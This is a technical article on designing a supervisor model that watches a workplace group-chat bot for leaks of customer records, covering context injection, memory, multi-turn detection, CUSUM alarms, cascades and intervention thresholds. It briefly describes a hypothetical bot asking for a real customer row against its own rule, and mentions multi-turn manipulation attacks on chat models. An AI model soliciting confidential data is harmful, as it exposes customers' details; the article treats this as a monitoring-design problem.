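In a voice chat, the builder also has to make sure the supervisor receives everyone's speech. In *How to have multiple participants interact with an agent*, a post on LiveKit's forum, a developer describes a meeting agent that responded to the first person who joined but not to the second. LiveKit's *How to set a fixed participant for agent audio processing* shows how to choose the one person whose speech the agent processes, but a supervisor needs a labelled transcript of each speaker.

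**The bot's own replies.** The supervisor should monitor the bot's replies too, although LiveKit's guide states that the agent's replies don't need policy monitoring. In Ana and Ben's chat, the supervisor needs message 5 to see that Ben's message 6 answers a request from the bot. That request also breaks the bot's own rule. A parallel supervisor couldn't retract it, but would have plenty of time to correct the bot before message 9.

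If the supervisor reads the bot's replies, it will also read the bot's warnings about customer data. The rule already includes a line stating that talking about such data is not evidence of posting it, because otherwise one warning could trigger another.

**Repeated breaches.** LiveKit's limit of one injection per category is too strict for a group. After warning the bot about Ben's plan, the supervisor would inject nothing when he posted the rows or when Ana posted some an hour later. The application should instead track the rule, participant and severity together, so that the bot gets a new instruction when Ben goes from a plan (severity 1) to posting real records (severity 3).

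**Threads.** Many platforms let people reply to a message in a thread. If the supervisor's window mixes all threads by time, Ana's "go ahead" may appear after the wrong question. If it contains only one thread, the supervisor may miss a plan that began in another. A reasonable compromise is to include the current thread with its opening message, plus some recent messages from the main chat, all labelled. Some applications give the bot a separate context for each thread, so an instruction about Ben's plan has to go into every thread where he might continue it.

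**Edited and deleted messages.** Ben could post a harmless line and then edit it to add the customer rows, so edits should trigger an evaluation, as new messages do. Slack sends applications separate events for edited and deleted messages. The sample in Slack's *message_changed message* contains both the time of the edit and the original message's timestamp. If the application stores the new text under the time of the edit, the supervisor will read the original and the edit as separate messages, while Ana sees only the edited one.

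If Ben deletes message 10, the application should remove its text from the bot's context and the supervisor's window, and leave a note that he deleted a message. Otherwise, the bot may keep asking him to delete something that is no longer there. Verdicts can also become outdated while the supervisor is working, so before the application injects an instruction, it should check that the messages behind the verdict haven't been edited or deleted since the supervisor read them.

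**Private chats.** Suppose Ben also has a private chat with the bot and asks there how to paste the rows. If the application puts the supervisor's resulting instruction in the group's context, the bot may reveal his question to Ana. Keeping each chat's messages, verdicts and instructions separate is safer, though the supervisor will then miss a plan that moves from one chat to the other. The private chat also needs its own notice if a supervisor reads it.

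**People who join late.** An outside contractor might join after message 8. The rule allows colleagues to mention a customer's name when they need it for their work, but the contractor may not count as a colleague. The supervisor needs an up-to-date list of who can read the chat, including its earlier messages, and should run an evaluation whenever the list changes. The contractor should see the notice about monitoring before writing anything.

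### Severity levels and forced replies

An injected instruction does nothing until the bot replies, and in a group chat it may be a long time before anyone asks the bot a question. This delay is a serious problem after message 10, when someone should ask Ben to delete the rows immediately.

A developer posting as Rahib_uzair_ahmed described a way around the wait in *Is a parallel Observer Layer overkill for real-time guardrails*, a thread on LiveKit's forum. The design was for a telephone agent and had two detectors. One looked for words such as "lawyer" or "password", and the other used GPT-4o mini to compare the conversation with a document of guidelines. The response depended on the severity:

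- For information, the observer only made a log entry.
- For a warning, it added a system message to the agent's context, as LiveKit's observer does.
- For a critical problem, it interrupted the agent and made it reply at once with new instructions.

The developer asked whether this was too complicated. One reply said it was not, but recommended waiting two or three seconds before each model evaluation so that several events could share one call. The keyword search would still run on every event and could start an evaluation immediately if it found something borderline. The reply also noted that a message added while the agent is speaking has no effect until that response ends, and recommended interrupting the agent for anything urgent, even at the warning level.

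Interruption is easier in text chat if the application posts replies only when they are complete. If a verdict arrives while the bot is drafting message 9, the application can discard the draft and have the bot start again with the supervisor's instruction, and neither Ana nor Ben will notice. A fast supervisor in a parallel layout can therefore sometimes stop the current reply without making the bot wait for a verdict before every reply. After message 10, when the bot isn't drafting anything, the application can make it post a request to delete the rows.

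### Several supervisors for one bot

Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service, divides the work further. Its *From LLMs to enterprise-grade agents* describes several supervisors for each agent, with different roles and models. One looks for attacks in what users write, including attacks that develop over several turns. Others check the agent's replies and actions. On high-risk topics, they can switch from observing to intercepting. If a correction would change the meaning too much or take too long, they can escalate or end the conversation. They can also guide the agent more subtly, for example by steering it around a mention of a competitor's product.

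Sierra's *Confidence in every conversation* distinguishes these supervisors, which run in parallel and review each response as the agent generates it, from "monitors" that evaluate every conversation. The monitors check qualities such as coherence and factual grounding, and flag conversations for staff to read. They help a company improve its agent, but they review finished conversations, so they can't change what the agent told the customer.

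Both posts are promotional. They show that a vendor sells this kind of design, but they give no error rates and too little technical detail to reproduce the system. The switch from observing to intercepting is still worth copying. Ana and Ben's supervisor could run in parallel while they discuss dates and row counts, then hold the bot's replies once the supervisor finds a plan to post records. Most replies would then have no extra delay.

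Separate supervisors for the participants' rule and the bot's rule would also be easier to test and correct, but they shouldn't edit the same text. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* warns that when checks run side by side and one changes the input, the result can depend on which finishes first. In the group chat, each supervisor can return its own verdict, and one part of the application can make all changes to the bot's context.

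### What the application remembers

Each evaluation is a new model call, so the supervisor has only the information the application gives it. LiveKit's observer keeps the caller's messages, the categories already injected and the two flags in the running program's memory. This is enough for a phone call, but Ana and Ben's chat may continue for weeks and should survive a restart. The application must store at least the last message evaluated, the concerns that are still open and the instructions that still apply. For systems with several agents, LiveKit recommends structured session data as the main record of important facts. The application may shorten or replace the conversation in a model's context, which makes that conversation a poor substitute.

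This matters most when one bot hands the chat to another. Suppose the handbook bot passes Ana and Ben to a bot that specialises in database imports. LiveKit's observer injects an instruction into whichever agent is active when the verdict arrives, even if a different one was active when the evaluation began. This works for Ben's plan because the new bot will answer him, but an instruction to correct something the old bot said may need rewording.

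Instructions from before the handover are easier to lose. In LiveKit's software, a new agent starts with an empty history unless the developer passes on the old one. LiveKit's suggested method for this leaves out system messages so that the new agent doesn't receive the old agent's prompt, but it would also leave out the supervisor's instruction. The observer wouldn't add the instruction again because it has already recorded the category as injected, so the import bot could accept Ben's rows.

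OpenAI's live voice sessions keep the conversation history after a handover. But in ordinary runs of its Agents SDK, input checks attached to agents run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that gives the final answer. The supervisor is therefore better attached to the chat than to a particular bot. The application can add every instruction still in force to a new bot's context before that bot first replies.

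### What to log

A useful log makes it possible to find out whether an instruction arrived in time. For each evaluation, the application should record:

- the messages in the window, by ID and version
- the versions of the rules, the prompt and the model
- the verdict, with its start and end times
- the instruction, if there was one, and the bot that received it
- the first reply the bot wrote with the instruction in its context
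- any handover, with the IDs of both bots

If the bot accepts Ben's offer in message 9, the log can show whether the supervisor missed the plan, the instruction came late or the bot did not follow it. Each failure needs a different fix. LiveKit's monitoring tool already records some of this information, including how long each step took, and LiveKit says it keeps full request and response metadata.

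Customers' details need masking here too, but LiveKit's observer doesn't mask them. It writes the first 80 characters of each user message to its debug log, which for message 10 would probably include a customer's name and email address. It also logs the evaluating model's description of each violation, which may quote the message. A builder who starts from this code should remove or mask both kinds of log entry before using it with real customers' data.

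## Detecting a breach that builds up over several messages

A supervisor that receives every message promptly can still miss Ben's plan if it judges the messages one at a time, because the danger is clear only from messages 5 to 8 together. A classifier sensitive enough to flag message 6 alone would also flag many ordinary messages about open files.

Different participants can also each post part of a breach. Suppose Ana writes that Ms Lindqvist has rung again, and twelve messages later Ben writes that "her date of birth came through as 31 February 1987". The rule allows Ana's message, and Ben's doesn't break it by itself because the date alone identifies nobody. Together, the name and date are part of a customer record, which breaks the rule.

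*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) calls this kind of problem "conversational risk accumulation" and defines it by three conditions. The conversation as a whole breaks a policy, every turn scores below the alarm threshold when a classifier reads it alone, and a score that takes earlier turns into account crosses its threshold. Two of the five forms listed in the paper match the examples above. Ben's plan is "intent drift", in which a conversation moves from a harmless goal to a forbidden one in small steps. The Lindqvist case is "aggregation leakage", in which harmless details add up to a sensitive one.

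The problem also occurs in real group chat. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) draws on about two million messages from public servers of four Roblox games, recorded as players saw them after filtering. The filters removed isolated explicit terms but often missed harm that emerged over a conversation, including grooming and the sharing of personal information. Some players responded by splitting a forbidden message over several lines.

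A language model flagged 7,254 of the 38,856 blocks of chat in the study, or about 19%. The model could raise false alarms, and the researchers checked only some of the flagged blocks by hand, so this figure isn't the filters' miss rate. The recordings date from 2024 and 2025, before Roblox's changes of 2026.

### Existing safety classifiers on whole conversations

The obvious remedy is to give a safety classifier the whole conversation instead of only the latest message, but results vary widely between classifiers and test datasets. Several tests report AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful conversation higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

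Mishra and colleagues tested two small open models, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, on full transcripts. Both scored close to 1 on synthetic conversations, but on attacks written by people, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 and Llama Guard 3 only 0.695. A good result on synthetic conversations is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will work on real ones. The 0.997 may also be too high, because the attacks came from one collection and the harmless conversations from another, so a classifier could score well partly by telling the collections apart.

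Mishra and colleagues found that in the original version of the attack collection, every gradual attack had three user turns and all other conversations had one, so counting the turns gave a perfect score. They matched the conversation lengths for their own comparison.

*PsychoPass* (2026) reports worse results for a larger and newer model, Llama Guard 4, on conversations in which a user tries to manipulate a chat model. The classifier caught 24% of the attacks when it read six turns and 10% when it read the first three. A simple statistical model of how the wording changed from turn to turn caught 72% after six turns, although only about a third of its alarms were correct.

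*Poly-Guard* (2025) tested classifiers on rules closer to those of a workplace, the policies of American lawyers' associations. With the American Bar Association's policy, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails caught 30% of violations in single requests and 32% in conversations, while its false alarm rate fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. With the Californian policy, it caught 20% in single requests and 28% in conversations. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught almost no violations in either format, probably because its standard categories don't cover professional conduct.

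More context therefore helps a little, but a classifier built for other harms may still miss most breaches of a company's own rule. The conversations in the first two studies were short, with one user and at most eight turns. Ana and Ben's chat may run to hundreds of messages, so the builder has to decide which messages the supervisor reads.

### Four kinds of memory

| Memory | What the supervisor reads | What it loses | Cost of one evaluation |
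|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | The last ten messages, for example | Everything older | Low and constant |
| Running summary | A short summary and the newest messages | Exact wording, and whatever the summarising model left out | Low, plus a model call for each update |
| Per-person record | Each participant's open plans and earlier warnings | Breaches divided between people, and anything with no field in the record | Low, rising with the number of participants |
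| Full history | Every message | Nothing, though the model may overlook things | Rises with every message |

A **fixed window** is the simplest choice. Stream's *AI Text Harm Detection (LLM)*, the documentation of a commercial moderation service, describes a model that reads each new message with "the last few messages in the conversation". Stream claims this catches harmful content split across messages, but it can do so only if all the parts fall within the window. Kaushik and colleagues used blocks of 50 lines, which kept the exchange between speakers visible and were short enough for a model or a person to read.

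In *To Facilitate or not to Facilitate*, Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026) showed people and language models six comments at a time and asked whether a facilitator should step in. They chose a short window because human facilitators online often consider only the last part of a discussion. That makes sense for an experiment that imitates human working conditions, but it doesn't show that six comments are enough to detect a breach.

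A window of ten messages covers everything Ana and Ben write up to message 10. It would not include both Ms Lindqvist's name and a date of birth posted twelve messages later. Windows should also overlap, because separate blocks of ten can split a plan between them.

A model can keep a **running summary** of the chat, condensing older messages and updating the summary as the chat goes on. But it may write "Ana and Ben are looking into rejected rows" and leave out that Ben intends to paste some of them. Each update starts from the previous summary, so later updates can't restore the lost detail.

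*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well memory systems answer questions about long, synthetic workplace conversations among several people. The best system answered 46.0% correctly, and an ordinary keyword search answered 43.2%. On questions about facts that had changed during the conversation, the best score was 27.1%. The researchers kept only questions that a search-based system had failed to answer, so the scores are probably lower than they would be in daily use.

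They also identify a design fault in existing memory systems, which resolve conflicting statements by overwriting the older one, even when the statements came from different people and both still matter. If Ana asks for invented rows and Ben still intends to paste real ones, the supervisor needs to know both.

The software that generated the conversations for *GroupMemBench* kept a summary of decisions, open questions and pending commitments, which it updated every few messages. The same format would suit a supervisor. Ben's offer in message 6 would go under pending commitments. The customer-data rule requires exact words as evidence, so each entry should also include the message numbers the application needs to fetch the originals.

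A **per-person record** is a small table that the application keeps outside the model. For Ben, it might contain "plans to post real rows, message 8, not withdrawn". It takes almost no compute to read, and it keeps Ben's plan available after a hundred unrelated messages have pushed message 8 out of the window.

A separate record for each person can't catch a breach that two people commit together. In the Lindqvist case, Ana's record contains a name and Ben's contains a date. The application can solve this with a second table, organised by customer, that lists which kinds of detail have appeared and where. The table should store "date of birth, message 31" rather than the date itself, or it becomes another copy of the customer's record.

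Simply counting personal details is unreliable. One part of Mishra and colleagues' system looks for names, places and similar details and weights them by sensitivity. It could rank harmless conversations about historical figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing above harmful ones, because the harmless ones contained more recognisable names. The supervisor could distinguish Ms Lindqvist from Marie Curie by searching the customer database.

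Reading the full history after every new message avoids these losses, but the number of tokens processed grows quickly as the chat gets longer. In a chat of 1,000 messages of 30 tokens each, a supervisor that reads only the last ten messages each time processes about 0.3 million tokens. Reading the full history each time takes about 15 million, or 50 times as many, without a prompt cache.

For a chat like Ana and Ben's, a mixture seems best. The supervisor could read a window of ten to twenty messages and the two small tables at every evaluation, and read the full history only when something looks wrong.

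### Forecasting when a conversation will turn hostile

Ben's plan is easier to stop before message 10 than after it, so the supervisor has to predict breaches as well as detect them. The most developed research on this kind of prediction concerns personal attacks. *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018) introduced a set of discussions between Wikipedia editors that all began politely. Each discussion that ended in an attack is paired with one from the same page that stayed civil, and a model has to tell the two apart before the attack appears.

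Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019) enlarged this collection in *Trouble on the Horizon* and added discussions from ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit. They counted a ChangeMyView discussion as hostile if a moderator had removed a comment for rudeness. Their neural network, CRAFT, updated its forecast after every comment. In one of their examples, two editors argue about the dates of a Belgian political crisis. No comment is openly offensive, but one editor keeps asking for a source and the other keeps dismissing the request. This repetition would not be visible in a window of two comments.

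CRAFT was right about 66.5% of the Wikipedia discussions and 63.4% of the Reddit ones, where guessing would give 50%. A version that read only the latest comment was right about 57.7% of the Reddit discussions. On Wikipedia, CRAFT's correct warnings came three comments before the attack on average, and more than half came at least three hours before it.

The later paper *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment* (Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard, 2021) tested a change in training meant to give earlier warnings. The change achieved this with a small loss of accuracy on clean data, but it seriously harmed performance on noisy data.

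*Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on 19,578 Reddit discussions, again half of them hostile. The best was Gemma2 9B, an open Google language model trained further for this task. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) then added a rule that sometimes delays the alarm. The table gives results on the same Reddit collection.

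| Model | Accuracy | Attacks forecast | False alarms in civil discussions | Average warning, in comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% | 4.7 |
| Gemma2 9B | 71.0% | 76.1% | 34.2% | 3.9 |
| Gemma2 9B with the delay rule | 70.9% | 68.4% | 26.7% | 3.8 |

Six years of work raised accuracy by about eight points. A newer model than Gemma2, which dates from 2024, might do better, but people find the task hard too. Kim and colleagues had nine volunteers read discussions one comment at a time and either raise an alarm or ask for the next comment. In the second round, the volunteers were about as accurate as Gemma2. They raised false alarms in 15.6% of civil discussions, compared with 36.2% for Gemma2 on the same sample, but forecast only 55.6% of the attacks.

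On average, the model's risk estimate was lower when the volunteers raised the alarm than when the model did, so the volunteers weren't simply demanding more evidence. They held back when they expected tempers to cool, and the delay rule imitates this. When Gemma2's estimate crosses the threshold, a language model writes ten possible next replies, and Gemma2 estimates the risk after each. If at least eight bring the estimate back below the threshold, the system waits for the next real comment.

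A language model can also forecast a breach by writing out how the conversation might continue. *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation* (2025) reports that this method often wrote the next turn for the wrong speaker. That error is serious in a group chat, where the outcome can depend on who replies first. For example, a simulation in which Ana objects to message 8 could wrongly suggest that no breach is coming, when in the real chat the bot replies before her and accepts.

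**Withdrawn forecasts.** A supervisor also has to recognise when a danger has passed. Tran and colleagues counted how often a model forecast an attack but had withdrawn the forecast by the end of the discussion. Gemma2 withdrew a forecast correctly in 8.4% of all discussions and wrongly in 6.6%. When it read only the latest comment, its accuracy fell by just 2.3 points, to 68.7%, but most of its withdrawals were now wrong (14.7% of discussions, against 10.0% correct). One polite comment was evidently enough to make it withdraw the forecast, despite the earlier quarrel. Ana and Ben's supervisor could make the same mistake if Ben thanked the bot or asked about row counts after message 8. The supervisor should close the concern only when Ben drops the plan, for example by agreeing to invent a row.

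### How far the results apply to confidentiality

A forecaster trained on hostility would be useless in Ana and Ben's chat, because they are friendly throughout. None of these studies tested confidentiality, and Kim and colleagues warn that their method needs careful adaptation and testing in any new domain. Their data come from English discussions in a few communities.

Breaches of confidentiality may be easier to predict than insults in some cases, because a well-meaning colleague often says what he is going to paste, while people seldom announce that they are about to insult someone. Ben says what he will paste twice, so a model that reads messages 5 to 8 mainly has to recognize his plan and hardly needs to predict his mood.

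Confidentiality breaches are harder to detect in other cases. A participant can paste a customer record as the first message of the day, with no build-up. The supervising agent may need facts from outside the chat to tell whether a record is real or invented, whereas an insult is usually visible in the text. Reddit's moderators have given researchers thousands of labelled examples of rudeness, but companies rarely have similar data on leaks. The warning time may also be shorter, because three comments on Wikipedia can take hours, while two colleagues can write three messages in a minute.

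The evaluation method can also be used to test a leak detector, although the accuracy figures are little guide to how well one would perform. A builder can replay whole conversations one message at a time and record whether the supervisor raised an alarm, how many messages remained before the breach, and whether it withdrew the alarm correctly.

### Adding up weak signs

If the supervisor gives each message its own score, the application still has to combine the scores. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a simple way to do so. *SafeDream* (2026), which applies it to attacks on chat models, credits the method to Page (1954). The sum after message t is

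S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t))

The sum starts at zero, and the application raises an alarm when the sum reaches a chosen threshold. The term x(t) is a log likelihood ratio. To calculate it, the application divides the probability of what it observed if the conversation is going wrong by the probability if the conversation is normal, then takes the natural logarithm.

Suppose the sign is any suggestion to show, send or accept customer rows. It appears in 30% of messages in conversations that are going wrong and in 5% of messages in normal ones. These rates are invented, and a builder would have to measure them. A message with the sign adds log(0.30/0.05), which is 1.79. A message without it adds log(0.70/0.95), which is −0.31. With a threshold of 4, alternating signs raise the alarm at the fifth message:

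| Message | Sign? | Change | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | +1.79 | 1.79 |
| 2 | No | −0.31 | 1.49 |
| 3 | Yes | +1.79 | 3.28 |
| 4 | No | −0.31 | 2.97 |
| 5 | Yes | +1.79 | 4.76 |

The sums use unrounded values. The lower limit of zero keeps a long harmless stretch from delaying a later alarm. Without it, twenty ordinary messages would take the sum to about −6, and raising the alarm would take six signs in a row instead of three.

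In Ana and Ben's chat, the sum stays at zero through message 4. The bot's request for a row in message 5 raises it to 1.79, and Ben's offer in message 6 raises it to 3.58. Ana's reply lowers it slightly, then message 8 raises it to 5.07, which sets off the alarm before the bot has answered. If the supervisor ignored the bot's messages, the sum after message 8 would be only 3.28 and the alarm would come too late, which is another reason to monitor the bot.

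Signs can carry different weights. If an explicit plan to paste real rows appeared in 10% of messages in bad conversations and 0.1% in normal ones, it would add 4.61, enough to raise the alarm by itself. *SafeDream* converts a model's risk score for each turn to log-odds and subtracts the average for harmless conversations, instead of counting signs. This is convenient, but the result is a true log likelihood ratio only if the model's scores are well calibrated.

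**The independence assumption.** Adding the terms is correct only if, within each kind of conversation, a sign in one message doesn't change the chance of a sign in the next. With that assumption and the rates above, the alarm comes after about 12 messages on average in a conversation that is going wrong, and about once in 600 messages in a normal one. *SafeDream* describes the method as provably optimal, meaning no other method detects a change faster at the same rate of false alarms. The standard proof also assumes independence and known rates.

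Chat constantly breaks this assumption because people answer each other. Ben makes his offer in message 6 because the bot asked for a row in message 5, so the two signs are partly the same evidence. A harmless joke about pasting the whole database, with two replies that continue it, would add 5.38 and set off a false alarm. The same problem occurs when people type one sentence over three messages, when a classifier mistakes "row counts" for customer rows every time, and when the application adds up the scores of overlapping windows, which counts each message several times.

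A builder can reduce the damage by counting repeated signs of the same plan once, merging messages that one person sends within a few seconds, and using complete recorded conversations to set the threshold. Another limitation is that six ordinary messages erase a single sign from the sum, so a plan from Monday is lost by Tuesday unless the application has stored it in Ben's record.

### Cascades

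Running a language model on every message of a busy service is slow and expensive. In a cascade, a cheap classifier clears most messages and passes the doubtful ones to a more capable model. DoorDash, an American delivery company, uses a cascade in SafeChat, which checks messages between customers and couriers ("Dashers"). *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025), an article on the company's engineering blog, describes two versions of the system.

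The first version had three layers. A free moderation service cleared about 90% of messages. Its threshold was low enough that it passed on anything remotely suspicious. A fast language model read the rest and passed about 0.2% of messages to a slower, more precise model. That model scored profanity, threats and sexual content from 0 to 5. If a customer's message scored at least 4 in two categories, the courier could cancel the order.

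After several months, DoorDash had about 10 million data points and used them to train its own classifier, which replaced the first two layers. According to Pereira, this classifier handles 99.8% of messages alone, usually in under 300 milliseconds. The messages it flags can take up to three seconds. SafeChat holds each message until the check finishes, so it can block a harmful one before the other person sees it.

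ZenML's *AI-Powered Content Moderation Platform for Real-Time Marketplace Safety* (2026), a summary of DoorDash's system, reports more than 4 million messages a day but says the cheap classifier filters out "90%+" of them. This may be a looser statement of the 99.8% figure, but the difference matters for a budget. At 4 million messages a day, the language model would read about 8,000 if the classifier clears 99.8% and 400,000 if it clears 90%.

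DoorDash reports that low- and medium-severity incidents have fallen by 50% since SafeChat launched. The company gives no comparison group and doesn't say how many harmless messages the system blocked, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall the cascade caused. The figures for speed and volume are better evidence that the design is practical at scale.

The published description of SafeChat's text check covers single messages, where a threat or an insult is usually visible. The same design would fail in Ana and Ben's chat if the first classifier cleared messages 6 and 8 separately, because the language model would never receive them. The first layer therefore has to send the language model conversations as well as single messages. The cumulative sum can select those conversations with little computation. *SafeDream* sets a second, lower threshold and starts a more computationally intensive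 analysis when the sum lies between the two. With a lower threshold of 3, Ana and Ben's sum would cross it at message 6, and the language model could analyze the full history while Ana was still writing message 7.

A cascade can't catch a breach if its first layer clears the conversation by mistake. If the first layer sends the language model 90% of the conversations that are heading for a breach, and the language model recognises 90% of those, the system catches 81%. The first layer should therefore send too many conversations rather than too few, as DoorDash's original one did. The application can also send the language model a small random sample of the chats that the first layer cleared, to find out what it misses.

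## Deciding when to step in

The supervisor has to judge both how likely a breach is and whether stepping in would help. By message 8, it may be fairly sure that Ben is about to paste customer records. If Ana had answered his offer with "not real rows, make some up", Ben would still have been planning to paste real records when he made the offer, but a warning from the bot would only have repeated what Ana said.

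*ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent for group work built around this distinction. The agent looks for problems such as a forgotten constraint or a repetitive argument, then decides separately whether a message from it would help. On turns labelled as needing silence in the test data, GPT-5.4 spoke 39.3% of the time with this procedure and every time without it. This comparison overstates the procedure's benefit, because the version without it simply wrote the next message in the chat. The results for turns labelled as needing a message are more informative. The published figures imply that the agent stayed silent on about 28% of these turns, and the language model that judged the results accepted 83.5% of those silences. In typical cases, the participants were already resolving the problem themselves.

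### Weighing a needless intervention against a missed breach

A needless intervention has a cost, such as an interruption or a false accusation. So does a missed breach, which may put a customer's details on the wrong screen. If p is the probability of a breach, stepping in costs (1 − p) × C_needless on average, and doing nothing costs p × C_missed. Stepping in is the cheaper choice when

p > C_needless / (C_needless + C_missed)

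If a missed leak is nine times as bad as a needless intervention, the supervisor should step in when the probability of a leak reaches 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. At that probability, it should act even though it expects to be wrong nine times out of ten. The threshold depends only on this ratio, which a company can set by asking how many needless interventions it would accept to prevent one leak.

The answer depends on the response, because a needless piece of silent advice does much less harm than a needless rebuke in front of a colleague. The costs in this table are invented:

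| Response | Cost if needless | Cost of a missed breach | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent advice to the bot | 1 | 9 | 0.10 |
| Public rebuke by the bot | 21 | 9 | 0.70 |

If the supervisor puts the chance of a breach at 60% after message 8, it should advise the bot but not have the bot rebuke Ben. The threshold also depends on severity. If the plan involved passwords and the harm from a missed breach were rated 99, silent advice would be worthwhile at a probability of 1%.

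The formula assumes that stepping in always prevents the harm. If it works only a third of the time, the expected benefit is a third as large, and the threshold for silent advice rises from 0.10 to 1 / (1 + 3), or 0.25. If Ana has already talked Ben out of the plan, or the bot isn't about to reply, the benefit is close to zero and stepping in isn't justified, however high the probability. The formula also compares one response with doing nothing. When several are available, the application should choose the one with the lowest expected loss. A public rebuke makes sense only if it achieves something that silent advice cannot, such as getting Ben to delete rows he has already posted.

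All of this requires the supervisor's score to be a real probability, meaning that about one in ten windows scored at 0.1 should contain or precede a breach. A language model's stated confidence may be far from the actual rate, and the cumulative sum from the previous section isn't a probability. A builder can check the scores by grouping a few hundred windows from recorded chats into bands by score and counting how many in each band contain or precede a breach.

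### Why most alarms are false when breaches are rare

Suppose a supervisor reads 10,000 windows a day across all of a company's chats, and 20 of those windows contain a breach. The supervisor detects 90% of the breaches and raises a false alarm on 2% of the harmless windows.

| | Windows | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 20 | 18 |
| No breach | 9,980 | about 200 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 218 |

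Only 18 of the 218 alarms, about 8%, are true. If the bot publicly rebuked someone after every alarm, it would make about 200 false accusations a day.

At the costs above, an alarm from this detector doesn't justify even silent advice, because its 8% chance of being right is below the 10% threshold. Advising the bot on every alarm would cost about 200 for the needless cases and save 18 × 9, or 162. The threshold for a public rebuke is 70%, so the detector would have to produce fewer than eight false alarms a day while still finding the 18 breaches, which is a false alarm rate below 0.08%.

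A second check on each alarm can remove most of the false ones. If a stronger model confirms 90% of the true alarms and only 5% of the false ones, about 16 true and 10 false alarms remain, so 62% are true. That is high enough for silent advice but too low for an automatic rebuke. The estimate is optimistic, because both models read the same words and may make the same mistakes. At a minute each, a person could check the remaining 26 alarms in half an hour, whereas all 218 would take more than three and a half hours.

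The same detector's alarms are more likely to be true in a chat where breaches are common. If one window in 50 contained a breach, as might happen while colleagues fix rejected customer rows, about 48% of its alarms would be true. An alarm in Ana and Ben's migration chat therefore deserves more weight than one in a chat about lunch. To know how much more, the builder needs separate counts for each kind of chat.

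### How people and models choose when to intervene

*To Facilitate or not to Facilitate*, by Tsirmpas and colleagues, provides the most direct comparison of people and models. It used six-comment excerpts from online forums, formal debates, broadcasts and other discussions, of which 721 remained after participants flagged the malformed ones. After the researchers trained them on facilitation tactics, ten experts in computational social science gave each excerpt three ratings from 1 to 5, for whether they would encourage some behaviour, discourage some behaviour, or do nothing. Six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, did the same task.

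Most of the experts chose to do nothing in most cases, and they were more confident about staying out than about stepping in. The models chose to intervene much more often. In 36 excerpts, no expert agreed with the models' majority verdict. The five most extreme cases were all calm exchanges of views and experiences, and the researchers suspect that the models treated neutral conversation as a chance to praise someone. A supervisor with the same tendency would keep praising Ana and Ben for routine remarks about their row counts.

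The models agreed with each other more than the experts did, which is a reason not to treat agreement between several models as proof that they are right. The experts' disagreements were often reasonable. In one argument about the First World War, some experts wanted to discourage someone because the aggression was rising, while others wanted to encourage the politeness of the first comments.

In a second test, Tsirmpas and colleagues gave the models a comment and the three before it, and had them predict whether a real facilitator had spoken next. They compared the models with ModernBERT, a small language model they had trained to classify such comments. The table shows the results across the collections for ModernBERT and five of the six prompted models. Precision is the share of predicted interventions that really happened, and recall is the share of real interventions that the model predicted.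 F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1, stepping in | F1, staying silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained | 0.400 | 0.555 | 0.478 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.316 | 0.986 | 0.476 | 0.007 |
| Llama 8B | 0.313 | 0.677 | 0.425 | 0.388 |
| Llama 70B | 0.253 | 0.197 | 0.194 | 0.659 |
| OLMo 32B | 0.285 | 0.149 | 0.162 | 0.716 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.236 | 0.105 | 0.121 | 0.728 |

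(The F1 scores don't follow exactly from the precision and recall beside them, probably because they are averages over several collections.)

OLMo 7B predicted an intervention nearly every time, yet its F1 for stepping in almost equals ModernBERT's. Facilitators wrote about a third of the comments in most of the collections, so a model that always predicts an intervention is right about a third of the time and misses none. This overprediction is visible only in the last column. Qwen 32B missed about nine in ten interventions. ModernBERT was more consistent because it avoided both extremes in all five collections with separate results.

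The classifier's advantage is partly due to training on examples from the same collections, which the prompted models didn't have. Even so, three in five of the interventions it predicted never happened. Raising its threshold barely improved precision and quickly reduced recall, so using the cost formula to set the threshold can't fix a classifier like this. The labels are part of the problem, since the test counted everything a facilitator said as an intervention, including "Thank you Joe".

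These results show the risk of using untested prompts more than they show what a current supervisor could do. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers ran them in compressed form with one generic prompt and no worked examples. The researchers also gave them only short excerpts, without the history that often explains why a facilitator speaks. Facilitation is also vaguer than enforcing a rule, because no text defines when a debate needs encouragement. Ana and Ben's supervisor, by contrast, has a written definition of a customer record to check against.

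In an earlier study, *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems*, Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2025) found the same tendency to step in during simulated discussions. They had language models play the participants, some of them trolls, and asked a model facilitator after every comment whether to respond. The facilitators responded at nearly every opportunity, although their instructions were to act only when necessary. Average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.184 without a facilitator and 0.03 to 0.04 lower with one. But giving the facilitator a detailed strategy instead of basic instructions did not significantly change what the targeted participant wrote next. Because the same model played the participants and the facilitator, these results are weak evidence of how Ben would react.

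Other research finds that models speak too little. In *When2Speak* (2026), models trained to choose between speaking and silence rarely spoke out of turn, but missed 74 to 79% of the moments when they should have spoken. *Speak for Me* (2026), which studies agents that stand in for an absent person at a meeting, also describes unwanted silence as the main failure. Whether a model talks too much or too little seems to depend heavily on the task, the prompt and the training. Adding "intervene only when necessary" to the supervisor's prompt may therefore make the problem worse if the supervisor already intervenes too rarely.

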